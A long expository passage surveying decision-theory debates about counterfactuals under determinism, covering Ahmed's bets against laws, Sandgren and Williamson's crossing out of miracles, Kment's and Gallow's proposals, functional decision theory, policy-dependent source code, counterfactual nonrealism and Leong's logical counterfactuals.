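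This advantage depends on miracles. Suppose that Suzie is going to take Bet 2, so P is true. In the closest worlds where she takes Bet 1 instead, the past is the same, so P is still true and she wins $10. She wins only because a miracle prevents the past from having its lawful effect. If she actually takes Bet 1, there is no miracle and she loses $1. Bet 1 is therefore worth $10 when she leaves it and −$1 when she takes it, while Bet 2 is worth −$10 when she leaves it and $1 when she takes it. Ahmed shows that the columns of the table could equally be labelled "the laws break" and "the laws hold" for Bet 1, and the reverse for Bet 2. Under CDT, Suzie bets against the laws of nature although she is certain that they will hold.

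Ahmed argues that a defender of CDT has to include the two $10 outcomes in the table, even if they can't happen. CDT evaluates an act by the worlds that would result from it, even when the agent is certain that those worlds aren't actual.

The case resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where CDT also recommends the option whose takers end up with less money. Many people defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but everyone to whom Ahmed described Suzie's bets, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1.

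Strict determinism isn't essential either. Suppose the laws make some fact Q about the past 20% likely if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and otherwise loses $1, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and otherwise loses $3. On average, she loses 20 cents by raising her hand and gains 20 cents by lowering it, but raising it is $2 better under CDT.

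An agent can also bet directly on a law. Suppose it is nearly sure of a deterministic theory L and must assert or deny it, scoring 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. Suppose first that L is true. If the agent asserts L, it scores 1, but it would also have scored 1 by denying L, because that would have taken a miracle that made L false. If the agent denies L, it scores 0, and it would also have scored 0 by asserting L, because that too would have taken a miracle that made L false. The options therefore tie if L is true. If L is false, denying it is at least as good as asserting it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, object that CDT therefore favours denying Newtonian physics, however confident one is that it is true.

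### Changing the past instead

Some philosophers hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Cian Dorr argues in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) that if anything had happened differently, history would have differed all the way back, though usually only very slightly until just before the event. On this view, P would have been false if Suzie had raised her hand, so CDT recommends Bet 2. A theory such as L also stays true whether one asserts it or denies it.

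In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment designs a bet against this view too, keeping Suzie's payoffs but changing the proposition. It now concerns the *actual* state of the world at noon yesterday, combined with whatever laws hold in the world under consideration. If the laws don't vary with her act, neither does the truth of this proposition, because "actual" refers to our own past. Raising her hand is again $9 better, even though she is still certain to lose by it.

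The exact wording also matters for those who accept small miracles. Suppose P combines the real past state with whatever laws hold, instead of with the actual laws. Hedden uses a bet of this kind in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*. The paper argues that under determinism either the laws or the past depend counterfactually on what we do, although we can't cause them to differ. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* applies Lewis's account to this bet. In a world with a miracle, no law covers the miracle, so the past and the laws there don't determine what Suzie does, and P is false. Bet 1 therefore loses $1 whether or not she takes it. Bet 2 is worth $1 if she takes it and −$10 if she leaves it. Under CDT, Bet 2 is better only if she is already more than 9/11 (about 82%) sure that she will take it. So both bets are stable choices, just as both bills were when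 the agent valued an unchosen bill at 0.

### Crossing out the miracles

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson (not the Timothy Williamson who defends vacuism) want to keep CDT but stop it from rewarding miracles. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose a three-step method:

1. Cross out every combination of an act and a state of the world that the agent is certain would break the laws.
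2. For each act, set aside the states in which it is crossed out, and rescale the credences in the remaining states so that they sum to 1.
3. Choose the act with the greatest expected value under CDT, using the rescaled credences.

Sandgren and Williamson illustrate the method with Simone, who is 99% sure of a proposition H about the past. If she accepts a bet, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. But H and the laws together determine that she refuses. Ordinary CDT values accepting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. The method excludes the outcome in which she wins the car, because she could win it only by breaking a law. Accepting is then worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. Sandgren and Williamson call it wishful to bet in the hope of winning the car.

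For Suzie, the method restores invariance because it values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, however likely she thinks she is to take either. It still recommends taking both boxes in the usual Newcomb's problem, because a mistaken prediction breaks no law. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it recommends taking both boxes in every version of the problem.

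The method works only if the agent knows which outcomes to cross out. Sandgren and Williamson leave open what Suzie should do if she is 99% sure, rather than certain, that P would settle her act. If she crosses out only the outcomes she is sure are violations, Bet 1 becomes the better choice again. If she also crosses out likely violations, the advice may change abruptly at an arbitrary threshold.

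Kment gives an example in which he thinks the method has nothing to cross out. Someone tossed a coin yesterday that lands tails 60% of the time. Suzie wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads. She wins $1 by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. P is false if she raises her hand and true if she lowers it, so she has a 40% chance of winning if she raises it and a 60% chance if she lowers it. But the laws allow her to win or lose either way, so Kment argues that the method agrees with ordinary CDT, which makes raising her hand 40 cents better.

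Its inventors accept that it doesn't help with asserting a law either. They blame the standard theory of counterfactuals for making laws too fragile. Kment describes two additions they consider. One uses impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are both intact even though together they rule out what the agent does. The other excludes bets on laws from the decisions the theory covers.

James Joyce would exclude Suzie's choice as well. He holds that if each possible state of the world allows only one act, an agent who asks what to do is trying to find out a fact, not making a decision. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case where the agent chooses among three acts and each possible state rules out only one of them.

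| | State that rules out act 1 | State that rules out act 2 | State that rules out act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agent can take either of two acts in every state, so even by Joyce's standard this is a decision. But act 1 earns the 100 only in the state where the agent can't take it. Someone who gives weight to every cell may choose act 1 to get the 100, and someone who refuses to call this a decision can't offer any advice. Crossing out the diagonal cells leaves acts 2 and 3 tied at 10. If Joyce's standard applied to states that include a program's text, a deterministic decision procedure would never make a decision.

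### Supposing that the option is compatible with the facts

Kment thinks an agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision plays no part in bringing about. He calls these facts *unaffected*, and in ordinary cases they include the laws and the whole past. He regards considering worlds where unaffected facts are different as wishful thinking, so he thinks the agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with all of them.

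Suzie values raising her hand at −$1, because raising it is compatible with the laws and the past only if P is false. She values lowering it at $1, because lowering it is compatible with them only if P is true. The method never requires a miracle, and it works for the version with the coin too.

Kment's rule gives the same values as EDT if the agent is certain that the unaffected facts settle its act, because an option is then compatible with those facts if and only if the agent takes it. If the agent is certain that the facts leave every option open, the rule gives the same values as CDT. If the agent is unsure which is true, it uses a weighted average of the two.

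This makes the advice in Newcomb's problem switch suddenly from taking both boxes to taking one. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks it 50% likely that the opaque box is full. If the agent believes the past gives its act a probability of 99.99%, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If it believes the past settles its act, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in EDT. Kment replies that the values depend on how likely the box is to be full, given that the option is compatible with the facts, and that this probability does change abruptly.

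A stranger result follows because each option gets its own assumption. Kment imagines three blackboards, exactly one of which carries a true message.

| Chance that the message is true | Is L true? | What the past and the laws allow |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | yes | only denying L |
| 10% | yes | only asserting L |
| 30% | no | either |

The agent is 70% sure of L. To evaluate asserting L, it sets aside the first message, which leaves L with a probability of 10/40, or one in four, of being true. To evaluate denying L, it sets aside the second message, which leaves L with a probability of 30/90, or one in three, of being false. So the agent should deny a theory it thinks is probably true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. The agent applies the same method to both options, but it compares them across different sets of possibilities.

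Kment's rule restores invariance in Suzie's bets as long as she hasn't ruled out either act. If she is certain that she will lower her hand, she is certain that raising it is incompatible with the facts, so the rule assigns no value to raising it, for the same reason that EDT assigns none to an option with probability zero. An agent that is certain of determinism also has EDT's other problems, such as leaving the $100 because it would take the money only if a cosmic ray struck its brain. This affects decision procedures in particular, because if a program counts its own source code among the unaffected facts and runs on a machine that makes no errors, those facts always determine its output.

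### Keeping both the laws and the past

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Dmitri Gallow outlines an account on which neither the laws nor the past would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, calls it an interventionist theory and isn't convinced by it. Such theories hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences.

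Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* shows how such a rule can make chosen and unchosen options comparable. A bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and a reliable oracle has seen that it will land tails. By the chances alone, betting is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, although the agent knows that it would lose. Centering corrects this value to −$50 for an agent that bets, but leaves it at $25 for an agent that doesn't. Gallow therefore requires that anything causally independent of the choice be held fixed. The coin then lands tails in either case, so betting is worth −$50 whether or not the agent bets.

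The difference returns if the choice affects which coin the agent tosses. A black coin lands heads two times in three, and tossing it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. Tossing a white coin neither wins nor loses money. The oracle reports that the coin the agent tosses will land tails. If the agent tosses the black coin, the report is about that coin, so the agent loses $90. If it tosses the white coin, the report is about the white coin, so tossing the black one would have had an expected value of ⅔ × $90 − ⅓ × $90 = $30. Gallow accepts both values as correct, but he criticizes CDT because its advice then depends on what the agent expects to do.

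Holding both the laws and the past fixed gives sensible values for asserting a law. If L is true, it stays true whatever the agent does, so asserting it is worth 1 and denying it is worth 0. But P also stays fixed, so Bet 1 still seems to be worth $10 when Suzie leaves it and −$1 when she takes it. Kment raises the same objection to a similar proposal by Nolan. Gallow's rule therefore helps with asserting laws, which the method of crossing out miracles gets wrong, but not with Bet 1, where that method does help.

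McNamara takes a different approach in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. According to Gallow, McNamara holds that in cases like Hedden's, we need not hold fixed either the laws or the initial conditions when evaluating the relevant counterfactuals. Bet 2 would then win $1 and Bet 1 would lose $1, whichever Suzie takes. This is the right answer, but an agent using this approach needs to know when it may let the laws or initial conditions vary.

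### Different desires, or a slip of the brain

An unchosen option also conflicts with the agent's reasons for rejecting it. *Why would you do that?*, a post by Schwarz, describes someone who decides not to walk to the edge of a cliff because he is afraid of heights. If he had gone, either he would have had different desires or his brain would have malfunctioned.

Suppose a man is afraid to go to the edge and stays away, but his desires would have been different if he had gone. He would not have been afraid, and he might well have enjoyed himself, so going to the edge comes out as the better option. Yet he was right to stay away, because he is in fact afraid.

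The same reading gives the wrong result for Professor Procrastinate, who declines to write a review because he knows that he would never finish it. If he had accepted, perhaps it would have been because he cared more about his duties, in which case he would have written the review, so accepting looks like a good idea. Schwarz adds that if an agent's desires always changed to suit whatever she did, every choice open to her would maximize expected utility, but surely people can sometimes choose badly.

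Now suppose that his desires would have been the same. He would then find himself walking towards the cliff despite having every reason not to. He would presumably turn round, feel disturbed and see a doctor. These are real drawbacks, but he isn't asking about them when he asks how good it would be to go to the edge. If he gives some probability to each explanation, his estimate will mix the two errors rather than avoid them.

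Both readings violate invariance. Suppose a frightened walker can get home by a cliff path or an inland path. The cliff path is worth −20 to him because of his fear, but it would be worth 5 if he weren't afraid. Taking it because of a malfunction, and then dealing with the confusion and the doctor, is worth −30. When the inland path is under water, he takes the cliff path, frightened but sane, so its value is −20. When the inland path is dry, he doesn't take the cliff path, and its value becomes 5 on one reading and −30 on the other.

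| What would explain his taking the cliff path | Its value when he takes it | Its value when he leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Different desires | −20 | 5 |
| A slip of the brain | −20 | −30 |
| No special explanation | −20 | −20 |

These errors can change what he does. Suppose the inland path is muddy and worth −25. If he expects to take it and thinks only a slip could put him on the cliff path, he compares −25 with −30 and walks through the mud, although the cliff path is better.

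In the comments, a reader whom Schwarz addresses as Dmitri uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to argue that the puzzle concerns counterfactuals in general. "If I had worn a pink shirt today, Bob wouldn't have noticed" may well be true if Bob is inattentive. But if a small miracle turned the shirt pink in the middle of the day, Bob would notice. We evaluate the sentence by assuming that shirts don't change colour and imagining that the speaker put on a pink one in the morning.

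Dmitri suggests that we make similar assumptions when we deliberate. We assume that the agent's beliefs and desires don't suddenly change when he chooses. We also assume that he acts for some reason, even if it isn't his strongest, and that this reason keeps motivating him until he has finished. So the man at the cliff is still afraid, but he doesn't turn round in bewilderment. We also assume that Professor Procrastinate can't stick to his plans.

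Schwarz objects that not every assumption we make in conversation is suitable for a decision. In the shirt case, we change what happened earlier to make room for the supposition, which a causal decision theorist can't generally allow. In one sense the man would also have regretted his decision and turned round, but that isn't the sense he needs. Dmitri agrees that someone has to specify which assumptions deliberation requires, and notes that the answer may depend on how we divide up an act. If the review is due in half an hour, we may count writing it as one option and ignore the possibility that the professor gets bored. If we count only *starting* it as an option, whether he continues is a separate question, and his boredom becomes relevant.

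Schwarz's last reply concerns a man who has no reason to go to the cliff and who, by assumption, doesn't turn round. Schwarz asks what the man thinks he is doing and what he would say if someone asked him. Either he notices his bizarre mistake and is oddly untroubled by it, or he doesn't notice and seems to have lost the ability to reflect on what he does. Dmitri's assumptions rule out one odd consequence at a time, without explaining why the others should be ruled out too.

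### Leaving out the explanation

Demski compares the Troll Bridge to chess. Suppose a player considering a queen sacrifice reasons that she would give up her queen only if she had lost her mind, and that she would then go on to lose the game. She will reject every queen sacrifice, including the ones that force checkmate. To judge the move, she has to work out how her opponent could reply and how she would continue with her ordinary skill, without first assuming that making the move would be a sign of madness.

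She leaves out the explanation of her choice and anything that follows from that explanation rather than from the move. Interventionist rules do much of this automatically, because they cut the choice off from its causes. The walker's fear and the professor's laziness stay the same, since neither is an effect of the choice. But the walker's bewilderment would be an effect of his act, so the cut doesn't remove it. And Suzie loses a dollar if she cuts her act off from the past.

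A better test is whether the same thing would accompany the option if the agent chose it after ordinary deliberation. Fear would accompany the walk along the cliff, as it does when the other path is under water. A malfunction or a small miracle would not accompany an option chosen this way. Suzie would lose her dollar on Bet 1 however carefully she deliberated, so she should count the loss. This test gives the intuitive answer in each case, and it amounts to requiring invariance.

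The test isn't neutral, however. If someone took both boxes in Newcomb's problem after deliberating in the ordinary way, a reliable predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty, but defenders of CDT deny that this counts against taking both. The test also doesn't replace judgments about impossible choices. The walker can look at days when the inland path is under water, but many agents never face a situation in which they would choose the option in question. They have to ask what would happen if their way of deliberating selected an option it doesn't select, and the answer depends on what counts as the same way of deliberating.

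## What is held fixed: the function, the program or nothing

If the agent is a program, its code shows exactly how it deliberates. We can suppose that the same program returned a different output, which is impossible. We can also suppose that the agent was running a different program, which is possible but may change more than the option chosen. Some writers avoid both suppositions by denying that there is any fact about what would have happened.

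### Keeping the function and changing its value

FDT holds the agent's decision function fixed and supposes that it has a different output. It then counts the effects across all instances of that algorithm (introduction to Soares's exchange at MIRI). *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends FDT with new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between a function and its instances *subjunctive dependence*. If working calculators in Paris and Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048, they show the same total because both displays depend on the sum, although neither calculator affects the other. If both calculators are also pink, that is only a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down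 what the Paris calculator shows would write something else if it showed something else.

To use this relation, the agent needs a variable for the output of its own decision procedure. Call it N. (The agent can have a name for this output without knowing what it is.) FDT recommends the act a with the greatest value of

E(U | do(N = a)),

where "do" means setting N directly, as in a causal model, and recalculating everything that depends on it. CDT sets the physical act instead of N.

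The twin prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Take the earlier game against an exact copy, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Soares and Fallenstein draw a graph in which arrows run from N to the agent's move and to the twin's move, and from both moves to the agent's payoff. The agent evaluates its options as follows:

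1. Set N to "cooperate".
2. Follow the arrows. Both players cooperate.
3. Record the agent's payoff, which is 2.
4. Set N to "defect" and follow the arrows again. Both players defect, and the payoff is 1.

A causal graph has no node N and no arrow between the two moves, so changing the agent's move leaves the twin's unchanged. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates.

| | Changing only the agent's move | Changing N |
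|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2p | 2 |
| Defect | 2p + 1 | 1 |

So CDT recommends defecting and FDT recommends cooperating.

As with the structural equations for the two bills, the agent applies the same operation to every option, and the operation changes nothing for the option it will choose. The values are 2 and 1 whichever move the agent will make, so the method satisfies invariance, provided the arrows don't depend on the choice.

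Yudkowsky and Soares defend this feature against an objection about Newcomb's problem. Fiona, their example of an FDT agent, is almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore 99% certain that the opaque box is full. She still doesn't take both, because she evaluates that option by setting N to "take both", and the prediction changes with N. Taking both therefore looks far worse to her than taking one, however sure she is that she will take one.

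The supposition can even change what the agent sees. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see inside both boxes, and the predictor fills the large one if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose that Fiona sees the million. Under FDT, her observation determines which variable she sets, namely her procedure's output on seeing a full box, but it doesn't fix the contents of the box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and Fiona would take both boxes if the large one were empty, the output "take one" has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The output "take both" has an expected value of only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, because she would usually have found the large box empty. Fiona therefore leaves the $1,000, although she can see that taking it would cost her nothing.

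Schwarz thinks she should take both boxes. He also disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that CDT has impossible suppositions of its own. They say that CDT changes the act while holding the decision function fixed, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Schwarz answers that when he considers taking one box, he imagines a situation in which his decision function outputs "take one box" and only the contents of the boxes stay the same. That situation is unlikely if the predictor is good, but it isn't impossible.

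### What else changes with the function

In the twin's case we know which arrows to draw, because the two programs are identical. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The opponent's move now depends on N and on a random variable. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should still cooperate. (If the opponent matched the agent less than 75% of the time, defecting would be better.)

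This opponent's rule refers to the agent, so a change in N clearly affects it. Suppose instead that the opponent's program doesn't refer to the agent, but that its moves have matched the agent's in 80% of past games. If its move depends on N, the values are again 1.6 and 1.4. If its move doesn't, the agent should hold it fixed, and defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating. The record of past games could be the same in both cases. Soares and Fallenstein ask which case applies to algorithms of this kind, and to opponents who rely on an imperfect model of the agent, but they have no general answer. They also ask how an agent would recognize even its own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscured code.

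Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and their own examples show why it matters. Relabeling a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, so that the predictor's forecast becomes the cancer, turns it into a graph of the smoking lesion problem. FDT needs a different graph for each problem, because the forecast depends on the agent's decision function and the cancer doesn't. Its recommendations to take one box and to smoke therefore depend on someone deciding to draw an arrow from the decision function to the forecast but not to the cancer.

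They nevertheless describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is fair for an agent that hasn't finished computing, since it also doesn't know whether the statement it is reasoning about is true. It is less helpful for Fiona, who is almost certain of her output but still needs a definite value for the alternative.

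Schwarz objects that the supposition has no clear limits, which is a separate problem from assigning probabilities under an impossible supposition. We understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But a function has no location in time or space, so if FDT recommended taking both boxes, every FDT agent in history would take both.

He also asks whether supposing a different output for one input changes the function's outputs for other inputs. Say FDT actually outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. If we suppose that it outputs A in the first, does it still output B′ in the second? If not, the agent may choose an act in the first problem because of what a different act would bring in the second.

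Keeping all the other outputs fixed isn't safe either. Suppose each twin in the prisoner's dilemma receives its player number as input. Player 1 and player 2 then run the same function on different inputs. If the supposition changes only the output for player 1, player 2's move stays fixed, and player 1 defects against its twin. To prevent this, a designer has to let the change spread to similar inputs and decide which inputs are similar enough.

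Schwarz illustrates the danger of letting it spread with a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make his life miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, while someone who followed CDT would have none and be happier. A commenter objected that the story leads to a regress, since the grandfather must have reasoned the same way. Schwarz replied that he meant the generations' choices to be only probabilistically connected, so the case involves nothing impossible.

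These objections don't affect invariance. The man assigns each option the same value whether or not he is going to have children, but all those values are mistaken because his method, though uniform, uses the wrong arrows or arrows that reach too far.

### Supposing that the agent runs another program

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a way to avoid the impossible supposition. The agent could go through a list of other functions, ask what would happen if it made its decisions with each one, and imitate the one that did best. They rejected the idea because of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has studied the agent's actual function, d. If the agent imagines using another function, f, but holds the prediction fixed, the prediction no longer matches the choice. To restore the match, the agent has to suppose that everyone who predicts d makes the prediction that would be right if d behaved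 like f, which again supposes that d has an output it doesn't have.

This argument assumes that the agent starts using the new function too late for the predictor to notice. If the agent had been using f all along, the predictor would have studied f. Schwarz asks why an FDT agent shouldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". This is an ordinary possibility, since there could be agents of that kind, whether or not they follow FDT. It also avoids the problem about children, because the man could be a different kind of agent without his father being one too.

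Kocurek traces the disagreement to an ambiguity in "the agent's algorithm". Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 7. The number 7 could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, because another ball might have come out. Similarly, "the agent's algorithm" can refer to the particular function that the agent actually uses, whose outputs could not have been different. It can also mean whatever algorithm the agent uses, which could have been a different one with a different output. Only the supposition about the particular function is a counterpossible. (Philosophers call this the *de re* reading and the other the *de dicto* reading.)

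According to Kocurek, the possible supposition is arguably enough to get the results FDT's defenders want. On this reading too, the agent takes one box, smokes, and stays in Damascus. This reading also suits people better, because they rarely know which algorithm they use, and their calculations should reflect that uncertainty.

The two readings can give different results when neither program was copied from the other. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop the same decision theory. An agent might then play the prisoner's dilemma against an alien program that happens to be identical to its own. If the agent had been running a different program, the alien programmers would still have written the program they did, and its move would be the same.

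| | The shared program in fact cooperates | The shared program in fact defects |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cooperating | 2 | 0 |
| Value of defecting | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is worth 3 if the agent isn't going to defect and 1 if it is, which violates invariance. If we keep the function and change its value, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, whichever the agent is going to choose. But if the opponent is a copy of the agent's own file, a different program in that file would have changed the opponent too. The possible supposition, that the file held a different program, then also gives 2 and 1. Whether supposing a different program satisfies invariance therefore depends on where the other instances of the program came from.

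Designers and theorists who look at a problem from outside often imagine the agent running a different program. Sjölander compares decision theories by imagining that an intervention, such as a policy or a course of education, makes a whole population follow one of them, and then measuring how well people do. Demski and Garrabrant agree that if one agent does badly, we can consider another in its place. They add that this requires already having divided the universe into an agent and a surrounding world with a hole for the agent, "which is most of the work".

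### Agents that know their own code

An agent that has read its own source code may seem unable to suppose that it runs another program. Kocurek calls the relevant condition Counterfactual Robustness. The agent must be certain that it would still be using its actual function if whatever algorithm it uses output a, and also if its actual function output a. Given some modest further assumptions, the two readings then coincide, because the agent has ruled out a change of program and only the impossible supposition remains.

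People seldom meet this condition. Kocurek grants that someone might meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and that a decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that they are certain they would follow it whatever it recommended. He thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their source code, and that FDT's defenders seem to have such agents in mind, since they often discuss what FDT itself outputs.

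Besides knowing its code, the agent must remain certain of it while supposing an output that the code doesn't produce. A woman on a train may be certain that the phone playing a tune is hers, and still say that if the phone had buzzed instead, it would have been someone else's. Likewise, an agent can be certain that it runs program A and still hold that if it had acted differently, it would have been running a different program.

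Jessica Taylor has proposed that agents should treat their source code as depending on what they do. In Taylor's example, a robot reads that its source code is A and then does X. Later it runs A on everything it had seen when it acted and finds that A outputs X. It would still like to say that it could have done Y. On Taylor's proposal, it can say this without supposing an impossible world in which A outputs Y, because if it had done Y, its source code would have been some other program B, and it would have read B instead of A.

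Taylor calls this *policy-dependent source code*. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every series of observations, and one program can't have two policies, so a different policy requires a different program. The drawback is that what the robot reads early on depends on what it would do later. Supposing a different program also means supposing a different past. If the source code was B, the programmers wrote B, and something led them to write it, perhaps a different random event or a different starting state of the universe.

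In return, proofs about the robot's actual program become harmless. Such a proof shows that A outputs X, but the robot evaluates Y by considering a world where it doesn't run A, so the proof can't make every conditional about Y true. Taylor concludes that the robot doesn't need the chicken rule.

### Unlikely programs in lucky worlds

The proposal doesn't determine which program B is. Demski objected that the most plausible world containing a suitable B might be very different from the real one. Suppose the robot has often had to go left or right, left has always paid $10, and right pays $5. Its program will go left again. To evaluate going right, the robot has to imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. Such a program may be most likely to exist in a world where experience like the robot's is rare and going right normally pays far more.

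Suppose that going right pays $100 in 10% of the worlds with such a program and $5 in the rest. Going right is then worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $5 = $14.50, so the robot goes right and gets $5. The value of going right also depends on what the robot chooses. If its own program goes right, the robot doesn't need to imagine another program or another world, and going right is worth $5.

Experience may not correct the mistake. Demski imagines a program with an exception that makes it go right whenever it has gone right less than a tenth of the time so far. If some worlds with this program are very lucky, the robot may find the program's behaviour attractive whenever the exception applies. It would then never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski describes the robot as copying a lucky agent because doing anything else would prove that it was not that agent. He acknowledges that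 he is speculating about how such a robot would reason.

Taylor accepted that this was a problem but asked whether keeping the program fixed was any better. Suppose someone designed an agent to maximize a quantity, and the agent goes right although left would bring more of it. Perhaps right brings more after all, perhaps the agent is maximizing something else, or perhaps it isn't a maximizer. Taylor argued that those who keep the function fixed must say that right brings more, which is the strangest of these explanations.

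This reply works against someone who asks why the agent would have gone right, but FDT doesn't need an explanation. It deletes whatever determines the output, sets the output to "right", and calculates a payoff of $5. The lucky worlds enter the calculation only because Taylor's robot treats going right as evidence about its origins, much as the frightened walker treated walking along the cliff as a sign that he had different desires. Taylor noted the resemblance to EDT. Demski found the approach more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to have the problem, and Taylor has since said that it works less well than it first seemed to.

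A commenter suggested a smaller change, in which B is exactly like A except that it returns Y in the present situation. The robot's history and the payoffs can then stay as they are, so going right is worth $5 whatever the robot does. Taylor agreed that this is one way to make source code depend on policy, but warned that a program with a special case might be the kind of "stupid" program that a troll under a bridge would punish. If the robot has a twin, it also has to decide whether the twin gets the special case, which is the question of which arrows to draw, applied to programs instead of functions.

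### No fact about what would have happened

Taylor had earlier held *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. There are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it gets, so the view doesn't require supposing a different output or a different program. While the agent is deciding, it is uncertain which action it will take, so several remain open from its point of view. For each action, it can check what result must follow if it takes that action, and then take the one with the best guaranteed result.

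On this view, the agent treats its options alike because it doesn't yet know which one is possible. Proof-based UDT works roughly this way, with the material conditional as its "if". Demski thinks conditional beliefs would suit the view better. Once the agent knows its choice, the uncertainty is gone, and every material conditional about the other options is true.

Taylor considers this the view's main problem, because it makes an option's value depend on who is evaluating it and when. Suppose two auditors review the program with the two bills. One has a slow computer and hasn't worked out what the program returns. She can show from the text of U() that taking the five leads to $5 and taking the ten leads to $10, so she approves of taking the ten. The other has run the program and knows that it returns 10. For her, "if it takes the five, it gets $5" and "if it takes the five, it gets $1,000"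 are both true, so she can't say that the program chose well.

A commenter argued that this doesn't lead to a serious relativism, because whoever knows more is closer to the truth. But here the auditor who knows more is the one who can't compare the options.

She could use the values that the program stored before it decided, just as Bonanno's Bob relies on what he believed before he chose a tap. She could then compare the options, but she still wouldn't know whether the stored values were any good. Suppose the program took the five because it had found a valid proof that taking the ten leads to $0. A nonrealist would find nothing wrong with that $0 value, because the conditional is true, the reasoning behind it is sound, and there is no further fact about the ten that could make the value wrong.

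Demski and Garrabrant say that calling counterfactuals subjective, or invented by the agent, doesn't explain away the mystery. Some ways of inventing them lead an agent to take the smaller bill, and a designer still needs to know which ways don't. Nonrealism is compatible with a uniform method, since the agent can ask the same question about every option while all of them are open. But it doesn't help secure invariance, because on this view an unchosen option has no value beyond what an uncertain reasoner can derive.

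### Forgetting what settles the choice

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong proposes that an evaluator who knows too much could deliberately restore the uncertainty. Leong objects to changing an agent's decision without changing anything before it, because the result is a person who has always been a defector and then magically cooperates. He prefers "raw counterfactuals", which are complete and consistent descriptions of how things could have been. If our knowledge leaves only one such description, Leong says we should erase some of that knowledge until several remain, and then compare them.

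With the two bills, the knowledge to erase is that the agent maximizes money, since this already implies that it takes the ten. This leaves only the knowledge that the agent takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Its average payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p dollars, which is greatest when p is 0, so the agent takes the ten without exploring at random or looking for proofs about itself. The fast auditor can do the same calculation after running the program, so she can now say that the agent chose well. Leong regards the chicken rule and similar devices as tricks that let an agent act as though it had forgotten.

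Leong also applies the method to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is never wrong. An agent that sees the million can infer that it will take one box, which leaves nothing to decide. So we erase what it is going to do, and with it the fact that the box is full. Two consistent cases remain. Taking one box is better, because agents that do so find the large box full and leave with $1,000,000, while agents that take both find it empty and leave with $1,000.

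This result requires two adjustments. First, the evaluation has to cover any agent that reaches the end of the problem, not just one that has seen the million. Second, the predictor has to forecast what an agent would do on seeing a full box, even if that agent takes both boxes and so could never see one. Leong suggests treating the forecast as the program's response to an input that *represents* a full box. A program can receive such an input even if the situation it represents could not arise.

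Erasing too much causes other problems. Suppose that an agent that takes one box will then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent that takes both will then choose between nothing and $10 million. If we have forgotten how the agent chooses, we can't say what taking one box is worth, because we don't know which amount it would choose afterwards. Leong's solution is to evaluate all three choices together as one policy. The best policy that starts with one box brings $1,002,000, and the best that starts with both brings $10,001,000, so the agent should take both.

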